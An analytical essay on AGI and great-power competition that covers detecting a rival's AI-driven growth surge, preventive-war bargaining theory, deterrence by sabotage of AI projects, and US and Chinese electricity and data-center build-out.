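Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND take the possibility of surprise more seriously. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), they begin with "wonder weapons", capabilities that AGI might suddenly give its first owner and that could upset the military balance. One example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not strike back in kind. They do not predict that such a weapon will appear. They also consider a broader shift in national power, and note that adopting a technology well has usually mattered more than inventing it.

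A wonder weapon would have to work in small numbers, and rivals would have to lack both a quick remedy and a version of their own. The atomic bomb met these conditions for four years, but only after an enormous industrial effort. Radar did not, because it needed a large network and rivals had it too. The weaknesses of 2026 required no factories, but a remedy already existed and two companies had found such weaknesses. They would have come much closer to meeting the conditions if a single government laboratory had found them and kept them secret.

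AI could also shorten some of the delays that Ding and Dafoe describe. People had to redesign warships and write training manuals to make use of electricity, but AGI could do much of that work itself. New equipment would still need sea trials and factories. Surprises in software are therefore possible even if their theory holds for most equipment. The most dangerous might be a better way to use sensors already at sea to find missile submarines, which could weaken nuclear deterrence.

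If the follower were seven months behind and made each discovery as soon as its own AI was good enough, the leader would have any new capability to itself for only about seven months. This would hold whether the capability took a week or three years to deploy, provided the follower could deploy it just as quickly. In seven months a government could read many secret messages, but it could not equip much of its army with a new weapon unless its factories were already highly automated.

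## Whether rivals would see the surge and respond in time

A growth surge would give rivals more warning than a secret weapon would, because no country could hide thousands of new factories. The warning would help them only if they understood it early and had a response that was less harmful to them than falling behind.

### What outsiders could see

The table lists the signs of a surge in roughly the order they would appear, with typical delays for today's published figures and commercial satellites.

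| Stage | What outsiders could observe | Delay | What the leader could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model progress | New releases, leaks, researchers who stop publishing | Months, or less for a country with good spies | Almost everything |
| Chip orders | Chipmakers' sales reports | Ten days to four weeks after the month or quarter ends | The final buyer and the use |
| Power use | Grid data, heat that satellites detect | Hours to two months | Who uses the power, and for what |
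| Construction | Satellite photographs | Days to weeks | What is inside the buildings |
| Robot output | Production statistics | Weeks for China's monthly figures, 9 to 21 months for worldwide ones | What the robots can do |
| Trade | Customs records | One to five weeks after the month ends | Little, because the other country records it too |
| National accounts | GDP | Two to four weeks after the quarter ends | Any figure the government stops publishing |

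Several of these signs would come before the growth itself. A factory takes six months to two years to build, and satellites can photograph the site throughout. GDP figures would come last. A quarterly figure usually appears within a month of the quarter's end, so on average it describes the economy of about two and a half months earlier. By then the economy would be 16 percent larger than the figure showed if output doubled every year, and almost six times as large if it doubled every month.

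Governments can withhold bad or sensitive numbers. In August 2023, China stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate after the rate reached a record high, and resumed months later with a new method. Buildings are harder to conceal, and seeing them can either raise or calm a rival's fears. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a handful.

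Progress inside AI laboratories would be the hardest to follow. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), expects outsiders to have trouble monitoring it precisely. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks that if AI took off over months or years, China would probably have time to notice an American lead. But he adds that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, so China might see the progress without expecting much to come of it.

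Rivals could also easily misread the first years of industrial growth. In Binder's simulation, electricity generation grows by an average of about 17 percent a year until it first doubles. China's grew by almost 15 percent a year from 2003 to 2007, and other countries treated that as an ordinary boom. To tell the two apart, a rival would have to know that robots rather than new workers were running the new factories.

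### Why a longer warning might not be enough

When American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, President Kennedy could demand their removal. A follower watching a growth surge would have no such event to respond to, because each new factory would be legal and would change the balance only slightly. Delaney describes how the United States could expand its computing capacity in similarly small steps, so that China never had a clear reason to intervene. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise sees no obvious threshold at which a country would decide to attack.

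Delaney points out that unclear limits can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew nobody would shoot. This works when the other side fears crossing the line, but it does not help a government decide when to spend a tenth of its output on a response. Participants in a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether a Chinese lead in AGI would last, but nobody has a reliable way to do this.

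Waiting for certainty would use up much of the extra time. Suppose a follower needed a year of unusual figures to be convinced, then took 38 months to rearm, as the United States did after May 1940. It would finish after four years and two months, just before the leader's electricity generation first doubled in Binder's simulation. The next doubling takes only two years, so a second year of hesitation would set the follower back much more than the first.

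A long warning might even be dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the risk of war is greatest during an extended period before AGI when states cannot tell how far ahead their rivals are, and that faster, more open development could be safer (Kreps and colleagues). Brundage disagrees, arguing that companies and governments tend to cut corners on safety and security when they race. If Kreps is right, several years of ambiguous industrial growth would give both sides more chances to misjudge each other.

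### Preventive war as a commitment problem

In a preventive war, a declining state attacks a rival to keep it from becoming stronger. Such wars are puzzling because fighting destroys things both sides want, so both would do better to agree on the division a war would probably produce. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that the rising state cannot commit itself to such an agreement, because nobody can make it keep a promise to be generous once it is stronger.

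Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for when bargaining fails. Two states divide something valuable every year, and state 1 is rising. They cannot avoid a fight if:

δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

M1(t) and M2(t) are what each state could secure by fighting in year *t*. *B* is the total value of what they can divide from that year on, and δ, slightly below 1, is the weight they give to next year compared with this one. The left side measures how much power shifts toward the rising state in a year. The right side is what the two states save by not fighting. If the shift is larger than the saving, the rising state cannot credibly offer enough to make the other wait.

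The condition becomes simpler if power shifts only once and both states care about the future almost as much as the present. Let Δ be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, and *d* the share of the disputed value that war would destroy. The declining state then fights if:

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

Suppose the two states start with equal output, and each one's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined output. The table shows the greatest losses at which war would still seem worthwhile to the declining state, if the whole shift in power came from one year's growth.

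| Rising state's output relative to its rival's | Its chance of winning after one year | Declining state fights if war would destroy less than |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 3 percent a year | 50.7 percent | 0.7 percent |
| Doubles every year | 67 percent | 14 percent |
| Doubles every three months | 94 percent | 31 percent |

Almost no war is worth fighting at ordinary growth rates, but a short, limited one might seem worthwhile at the rates Binder expects from a fully automated economy. Output takes time to become military power, though, so the actual shift in power in the first year would be smaller than the table suggests.

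Krainin (2015) showed that even a relatively slow shift in power can also cause a preventive war if it persists, sometimes after a delay. Suppose war would destroy 20 percent of the value in dispute and the rising state's relative output doubled every year. After three years, the rising state's chance of winning would be 89 percent. Even if it gave its rival everything in dispute for those three years, a rival that discounted the future at 5 percent a year would do slightly better by fighting at the start. If the rising state's relative output grew by 3 percent a year instead, it could keep its rival satisfied with much smaller concessions each year.

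If nuclear war would destroy more than half of what the two sides were disputing, no shift in power could satisfy the simplified condition, because a side's chance of winning cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points. In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that greater productivity would not let a leader conquer a nuclear-armed state, so rivals have less reason to take extreme measures to prevent such gains. They might still consider sabotage, which is far less destructive than war if it does not escalate.

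Powell also describes how war can start without a sudden shift in power. A state may fight because arming forever to deter a rival would cost more than a war that might remove the threat. A follower might reason this way if it had to spend a fifth of its output on its military every year just to avoid falling further behind.

### What the follower cannot see

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to build weapons rather than from economic growth. A rival that can see such a program perfectly can deter it by threatening to attack. If the rival's view is imperfect, the state may be tempted to build the weapons in secret, and a rival that expects this may attack without proof. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over weapons programs that turned out not to exist.

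This helps explain why some economic booms cause little alarm. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* gives the example of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s, which grew quickly relative to the United States but chose not to build powerful militaries or nuclear weapons. Washington never saw them as security threats. Both were also American allies, so a surge by China or the United States would be much harder for the other to accept.

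An AI-driven surge would be easy to see, but its military purpose might not be, since the same robots could make cars or missiles. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, say AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are nearly identical, and inspections strict enough to tell them apart would expose military and commercial secrets. Automated factories would pose the same problem, because a follower could count them from space and still not know whether they were a threat.

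### Germany's fear of Russia and Britain's acceptance of America

German leaders before 1914 often spoke of Russia's growth as a threat, though by Maddison's estimates Russia's economy grew only slightly faster than Germany's between 1900 and 1913. Russia's military program, due for completion in 1917, alarmed the German general staff most. It was meant to add nearly half a million men to the peacetime army, and French loans were helping to build railways that would carry Russian troops west faster. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready.

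In the spring of 1914, Germany's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the foreign minister that Germany should fight soon, because its enemies would be too strong in two or three years. Historians disagree about how much this fear influenced Germany's decisions that July, compared with its commitment to Austria-Hungary. But the case fits Powell's condition well, because Moltke expected a large shift in power within a few years, and many German leaders hoped the war would be short, with limited losses.

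Britain accepted a much larger economic shift when the American economy overtook its own. It agreed to arbitration over Venezuela's border after American threats in 1895. In 1901 it let the United States build and fortify on its own a canal across Central America, and by 1906 it had withdrawn most of its forces from North America. The head of the Admiralty had privately admitted in 1901 that the Americans could build a bigger navy than Britain's if they chose to pay for it.

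The United States had a small army on the other side of an ocean, while Germany was building a battle fleet across the North Sea. Britain could not have defended Canada easily, and it bought much of its food and cotton from the Americans. The shift in power also took decades, so no single year seemed like the last chance to stop it. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Randall Schweller adds that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. Many scholars would now count the invasion of Iraq as one. Because the finding covers only democracies, it would offer little reassurance to an American leader worried about China's response.

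Scholars cannot easily test such explanations across many wars because, as *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out, they need to know what shift in power leaders expected. But the two cases suggest that a follower would react more strongly to weapons within reach and a deadline than to growth alone. An AI surge could compress America's 19th-century rise into a few years. If the leader rearmed at the same time, the follower's position would be much more like Germany's in 1914 than Britain's in 1900.

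### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to respond with sabotage. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Any state seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would have to assume that its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded.

The attacks would escalate. Spies would find out what the project was doing, and then insiders or hackers would quietly damage its training runs. If that failed, a rival could openly attack the power or cooling systems of data centers, and finally bomb the data centers or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think defense is impractical, since an underground data center might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to put data centers far from cities, make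 clear which actions would provoke which responses, and accept inspections.

Delaney divides the prediction of a standoff into three steps. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If it did so, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives the standoff a probability of about 25 percent. The figures are personal judgments, but Delaney finds much of the reasoning strong and still considers the standoff far from certain.

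Mazarr is more critical. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence quickly might also be able to block an attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in small steps and at different times in different fields, so he thinks the threat of attack would create more danger than it removed.

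His objections are stronger for a growth surge than for a single AI project. A project to build superintelligence might depend on a few huge data centers, but an automated economy would have thousands of factories, mines and power plants. If its industry doubled every year, an attack that destroyed a tenth of that industry would set it back by only about eight weeks. Destroying half would set it back by a year and would clearly be an act of war. An attack on something scarce, such as a chip factory, could cause a much longer delay, so sabotage would work best before the surge had properly begun.

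Hendrycks and colleagues also want MAIM to spare ordinary commercial AI, with states distinguishing destabilizing projects from data centers that merely serve consumers. That distinction makes sense if the danger is a secret superweapon. In a growth surge, however, the commercial data centers would direct the robots and run the factories, so MAIM would protect the uses of AI that shifted the balance of power.

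### Preventive action by the leader

The leader might also attack the follower. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three ways the race for AGI might lead to preventive war. They judge war unlikely, but think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

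Their finding fits Powell's reasoning if technology spreads. While the leader is pulling ahead, it gains by waiting and has little reason to fight. Once the follower begins to catch up, the leader's relative power declines. The risk of an attack by the leader may therefore be highest if leads fade, as some people expect, and at the point when the follower has obtained the technology but not yet built much with it.

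According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about what AGI will do could make leaders feel more pressure to act, but could also discourage them from taking large risks against a danger they cannot measure. Mueller adds that, rather than sabotage American AI, China might prefer to let the United States reach AGI first and then to steal or copy the results, relying on its own ability to put them to use.

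### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making attacks pointless rather than threatening to carry them out. Drawing on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

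Mazarr proposes a similar alternative to MAIM, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI and back the promise with better intelligence, continued investment and stronger defenses across society. Mueller warns that such protection is expensive and that an attacker can choose to attack whatever is left unprotected. But many of the measures, such as spare capacity and better ways to identify attackers, would not threaten anyone else.

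These strategies suit sudden dangers, such as a cyberattack or a new weapon, because a country that can withstand the initial damage has time to recover. They do much less for a country whose rival is outgrowing it. Resilience would only give that country time to grow, and its share of world output could still shrink from a half to a tenth even if it protected every data center it had.

### What a follower could do about growth

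The most direct way for a rival to use that time is to imitate the leader. If a follower obtained comparable AI 3 to 10 months after the leader, and only then spent 6 months to 2 years building factories, it would run about 9 to 34 months behind. If output doubled every year, an otherwise equal leader would have between 1.7 and 7 times the follower's output. A follower that built the factories before it had the AI could cut its lag to 3 to 10 months, but it might build too early or build the wrong things, as the Soviet Union did with its aircraft in the 1930s.

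A follower could also form a bloc with other countries. Davidson's equation implies that the leader could not outgrow a bloc that included most of them. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, which helped it concentrate on Germany. But allies expect something in return, and the leader could offer each of them cheap robots to leave the bloc.

Denying the leader essential inputs is quicker. In April 2025 China began requiring licenses for exports of seven rare earth metals and magnets made from them, and the next month Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it lacked magnets. Robot motors commonly need such magnets too. But the pressure weakens as the target finds other suppliers. By July the US government had agreed to become the largest shareholder in the main American rare earth producer. Sytsma's simulations suggest that denial works better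 early, when a follower is least sure that denial is needed.

Arming protects a follower from attack, and a secure nuclear force would protect it from conquest, but weapons can't be used to build more factories. If industrial capital doubled every year, each dollar the follower spent on missiles would cost it eight dollars' worth of factories after three years. A follower would therefore want just enough forces to deter an attack and would put everything else into growth.

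Bargaining could in principle leave both sides better off, since an economy that doubled every year would soon have plenty to share. But the leader might stop sharing once it no longer needed the follower's consent, which is the commitment problem Fearon identified. Limited pressure might help the follower judge whether the leader was sincere. In the model in *Hedging for Better Bets*, mild containment by a declining state makes faking cooperation less attractive to a rising state, so real cooperation becomes more believable.

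The follower would be safer if it received machines instead of a promise of later payment. Money due in ten years depends on the leader's goodwill, but robots and factories on the follower's own territory would make it stronger at once. If the leader's output doubled every year and it supplied enough equipment and designs for the follower's output to grow by 50 percent a year, then under the same assumptions as before, the leader's chance of winning a war would rise from 50 to 57 percent in the first year, compared with 67 percent without the deal. A leader that wanted to dominate would refuse, so the follower would have to ask for the deal while the leader still needed its minerals, parts or markets.

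## Energy, permitting and data centers as instruments of strategy

A country trying to outgrow its rivals would need electricity before almost anything else, because data centers, robots and metal smelters all run on it. In Binder's simulation, the electricity supply also takes the longest to expand. If growth can make a country dominant, the officials who approve power plants, transmission lines and building permits help decide which country becomes dominant. In *fp week in review 46*, the analyst Fedasiuk says he thinks computing power will be central to the competition between the United States and China.

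### From a power plant to AI labor

A power plant generates electricity, transmission lines carry it to a data center, and servers there run the AI systems. Companies can prepare several of these parts at once, so the slowest one determines when the systems can start running. If the chips arrive in a year and the building takes 18 months, but the grid connection takes five years, finishing the building sooner won't let the data center start any earlier.

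Connecting to the grid is often the slowest step in the United States. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that power plants completed in 2023 had typically taken about five years from the first request to join the grid, compared with less than two years for those completed in 2008. In 2025, large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, took about two and a half years to arrive.

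Permits can take longer than construction. Developers began planning SunZia, a transmission line of about 885 kilometers from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 but did not start building it until 2023. Completion is due in 2026. China began building a 2,260-kilometer line from Hami to Chongqing in 2023 and opened it in June 2025. China builds somewhat faster, but most of the difference in total time came from the 17 years before work on SunZia began.

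### What one gigawatt can run

Suppose a data center receives one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If cooling and power conversion use a fifth of it, 800 megawatts reach the servers. If each AI chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of memory and networking, the site can run 400,000 chips. The developers of a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, planned for roughly that number.

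Nobody knows how many chips it would take to run an AI that could replace a worker. The table assumes the chips run all year, or 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year.

| Chips needed to run one AI worker at human speed | Full-time employees one gigawatt could replace |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 20 million |
| 1 | about 2 million |
| 10 | about 200,000 |

Even at today's prices, a data center owner loses far more money by waiting for power than it would spend on the power. At 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for a one-gigawatt data center costs about $530 million a year. Renting out its chips for $2 an hour each would bring in about $7 billion a year. Paying three times the normal price for electricity would add about $1 billion a year, so a company with idle chips has good reason to buy its own generators. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI ran its first large data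 center, in Memphis, partly on gas turbines while it waited for grid power.

### American and Chinese electricity

Patterson writes that China already generates twice as much electricity as the United States. The table combines figures from the US government and China's National Energy Administration with estimates from the International Energy Agency (IEA). A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and one gigawatt of capacity running all year produces 8.76 terawatt-hours.

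| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Total electricity | about 4,390 terawatt-hours generated (2026 forecast) | about 10,400 terawatt-hours used (2025) |
| Yearly growth in use | about 90 terawatt-hours, or 2.2 percent (2026 forecast) | about 500 terawatt-hours, or 5 percent (2025) |
| New capacity in 2025 | 53 gigawatts | more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar alone |
| Data centers' use in 2024 | about 180 terawatt-hours | about 100 terawatt-hours |
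| Expected rise in data centers' use by 2030 | about 240 terawatt-hours | about 175 terawatt-hours |

EconoTimes reported the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) forecast for American generation in December 2026, and Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) gives the EIA's forecast growth rate.

Comparing new generating capacity exaggerates China's lead over the United States, because solar panels and wind turbines produce far less than their maximum on average. Growth in electricity use is a better measure. Each year, China's use rises by enough to supply about 57 one-gigawatt data centers, and American use by enough for about ten.

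American developers planned to add a record 86 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Solar was to make up 51 percent, batteries 28 percent and wind 14 percent. By midyear, developers had finished much less than half of the total. Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026* counts 11.5 gigawatts of new solar, about a quarter of the solar planned for the year, and 8.2 gigawatts of batteries, about a third of the planned batteries. Developers often finish projects in December, so the full-year total could still come much closer to the plan.

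Even the full 86 gigawatts would supply far less electricity than an industrial explosion would need. If solar plants ran at 25 percent of capacity on average, wind turbines at 35 percent and the remaining plants at 60 percent, they would generate about 165 terawatt-hours a year. That is less than 4 percent of American generation, before subtracting the output of plants that close. Binder's first doubling requires growth of about 17 percent a year, which would take more than four times as much new electricity.

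### What the United States has done

The Trump administration made energy part of its AI strategy in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for faster permits, a larger grid and data centers on federal land. On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts. The Department of Energy had already set a goal of having data centers running on its land by the end of 2027, and it then picked four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Since May 2025, it has also used emergency powers to keep some old coal plants open, which supplies power sooner than building new plants would.

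Other policies work against this goal. Trump stopped new federal permits for wind farms in January 2025, but a judge overturned the freeze that December. Congress cut tax credits for wind and solar power in July 2025. Yet solar, batteries and wind made up 93 percent of the capacity planned for 2026. Lewis (2026, *EIA*) reports that developers expected to add 82.7 gigawatts of renewable power and storage in the 12 months after September, while fossil-fuel capacity shrank.

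Changing the grid rules has been slower. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, to standardize and speed up connections for large users. In June 2026 FERC found that the major grid operators' rules appeared inadequate for data centers and required the operators to fix them. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if they failed (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) notes that the decision did less than the administration had wanted.

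PJM, the largest American grid operator, serves northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. It proposed cutting power to large users during shortages if they had not arranged matching new generation. In October FERC rejected most of the plan, partly because it intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The next month PJM proposed studying new power plants and new large users together in one year-long review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That could remove years of delay, but the lines and transformers would still take time to build.

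### What China has done

China began directing data centers toward cheap power in 2022 with its "East Data, West Computing" program. It set up eight national computing hubs, several in western and northern regions with plenty of wind, sun or coal. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments there have cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that use Chinese chips. In January 2026 the state-owned State Grid said it would invest 4 trillion yuan, about $570 billion, over five years.

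Beijing also wants industry to use AI widely. A plan from August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. In the New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution names energy and deployment as China's advantages. He thinks it is hard to call the competition a race because the United States and China have such different goals for AI.

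Not all of China's data center construction has been useful. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that Chinese developers had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, and that at least 150 were running by the end of 2024. It cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was idle. Local officials had encouraged investors who knew little about AI, and many sites had the wrong chips or were too far from customers.

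### How the leader in models could lose the industrial phase

The leader in AI models needs data centers first, but an industrial explosion also needs smelters, machine shops and robot factories, which can use much more power than data centers. Smelting a ton of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so one gigawatt is enough to make roughly 625,000 tons a year, almost as much as the United States made in 2024. China made 43 million tons that year, and its aluminum smelters alone used about three times as much electricity as all American data centers.

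China also had about 2 million industrial robots in its factories in 2024, roughly five times as many as the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Chinese factories installed 295,000 that year, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed 34,000.

If both countries' industrial output doubled every year once they had AGI, the United States would need a head start to make up for its smaller industrial base.

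| | China's level as a multiple of America's | American head start needed if industry doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing output | 1.6 | 8 months |
| Electricity | 2.4 | 15 months |
| Industrial robots in use | 5 | 28 months |

Chinese open-weight models are about 3 to 10 months behind the best American ones. A head start of that length would barely offset China's lead in manufacturing and would not offset its lead in electricity or robots. It would offset even less early in the build-out, when growth is slower. If electricity took 4.3 years to double, as it does at first in Binder's simulation, the United States would need to start more than five years earlier to match China's supply.

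The comparison leaves out chips, which are the strongest American advantage. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's best AI system used about 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation as Nvidia's. China's larger power supply could roughly cancel that disadvantage, but only if China could make or buy enough chips. A country short of chips might lack the computing power to control millions of robots, even if it had enough electricity to run them.

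The United States could also build in space, where China has less capacity. In a November 2026 podcast listed in Forethought's *ForeWord*, Davidson and Avi Parrack discuss whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. Once SpaceX's Starship rocket is in service, the United States could have around 99 percent of global launch capacity. But building in space would first require rockets, robots and power equipment from factories on Earth, so a lead in space would probably help too late to decide who is ahead in the first years.

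### Whether authoritarian governments would build faster

In their January 2026 podcast, Davidson and MacAskill ask whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. One reason they might is that they can more easily hold down consumption and reinvest more. Binder gives growth rates for around-the-clock production with and without consumption. At those rates, an economy that reinvested everything would be almost four times as large after five years as one with normal consumption. No government could reinvest everything, but China already invests about 40 percent of its output, compared with about 22 percent in the United States.

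Authoritarian governments can also take land and overrule local objections. This power matters most if permitting is what delays construction, as it was for the SunZia transmission line. Their leaders may also worry less about voters who have lost their jobs to robots, although they still have reason to fear unrest.

A government that can build quickly can also build the wrong things, as China did with its idle data centers. AI might plan better than local officials. A commenter on Forethought's podcast page accepts that superintelligence could do much of the calculation that markets do now, but doubts that, without prices, it could learn what people want. That would be a serious problem for an economy serving consumers, but less of one for a government that mainly wanted steel, robots and power plants.

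Democracies have also built very quickly when they felt threatened, as the United States did in the Second World War. China's advantage is therefore greatest in peacetime, and could shrink if Americans came to see slow construction as a threat to their security. But by then China might already have the larger automated industry.

### Whether electricity is the tightest limit

Some people doubt that a shortage of electricity will hold the United States back. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that American companies could get enough power for AI through gas, solar and more flexible use of the grid, even if they had to pay more. Higher prices would not stop them, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI.

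Researchers at Duke University found in 2025 that the existing American grid could supply about 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their consumption by an average of 0.25 percent over the year. Grid operators build for the few hours when demand peaks, which leaves much of their capacity idle the rest of the time. That idle capacity could power many data centers years before new power plants were ready, provided the data centers' owners accepted brief interruptions or had batteries.

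Workers may be scarcer than power. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) describes electricians leaving Abilene for sites that pay at least three times as much. A builders' association estimated that the American construction industry as a whole, not just data centers, needed 349,000 more workers in 2026. But Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella said in November 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked powered buildings for them.

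The limits differ from company to company, and relieving one soon exposes another. Spare grid capacity can meet the needs of data centers more easily than those of an automated economy. American data centers use about 4 percent of the country's electricity, so doubling their use would be manageable. Doubling American industry would require many new power plants, and Enerdata's figures show industry's electricity use rising by only 1.2 percent in 2026.

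### Debt and overbuilding

The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system, Reuters reported. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. If the AI company failed, the chipmaker would lose both its investment and a customer.

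A gigawatt of AI data centers costs roughly $50 billion, so $300 billion would pay for about six gigawatts. If profits disappointed, lenders could stop financing new sites just as the country needed more. But a crash would not destroy what companies had already built. Many investors in Britain's railways lost money in the 1840s, but the country kept the railways. Power plants and transmission lines last for decades too, though AI chips may be obsolete in about five years.

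Overbuilding is a bigger danger to investors than to a country trying to increase its capacity, unless a crash halts construction for years. China's state banks and companies could keep construction going through a slump, but they could also waste money on projects that nobody needs.

### Electricity bills and local opposition

In PJM's region, the price of guaranteeing enough power plants rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $333 for 2027–28, largely because of expected demand from data centers. Utilities pass much of this cost on to households. Even at that price, PJM could not secure enough capacity. EconoTimes reports that the auction for 2028–29 fell 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's reliability requirement.

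Candidates from both parties campaigned on such bills in the 2026 midterm elections, according to the law firm WilmerHale. The news site Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Those local votes may affect data centers more than the national result does, because towns and counties control zoning.

Governments can also halt projects. In July 2026, New York paused some environmental permits for large new data centers for up to a year. Developers had already asked to connect projects totaling nearly 12 gigawatts to its grid. Ireland, where data centers use almost a quarter of the country's electricity, effectively froze new connections around Dublin for three years. It now requires new data centers to provide generation or storage on site or nearby. *The battle for megawatts* (2026), by an investor in AI infrastructure, argues that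 governments should expand power supply instead of restricting data centers.

That would remove one cause of the opposition, but households would still object if they had to pay for the expansion. Making data centers supply their own power, as Ireland does, protects households better and may be faster where the grid is full. When a single state pauses construction, the construction mostly moves elsewhere. Pauses would slow the whole country only if Texas, Virginia and other states with many data centers adopted them too.

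### Building abroad

American companies can also avoid these limits by building data centers in other countries. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and its partners planned to use one gigawatt of it. The Council of Economic Advisers describes Pax Silica, a wider American partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar.

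Sites abroad give a leader computing power sooner, but another government controls the land and the electricity. They may also be harder to defend. EIA's October *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) assumes that fighting in the Middle East will restrict oil exports through the end of the year, and mentions attacks on a Saudi pipeline. A data center that depends on gas or power lines in the same region could be an easy target.

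The United States could reduce the risk by keeping its most capable models at home and using foreign sites for ordinary commercial work. It would still lose the income and computing power from those sites if a host country cut off its access. But the hosts' ability to do so might reassure everyone else. Forethought recommends spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries so that no single government or company could control all the most powerful AI.
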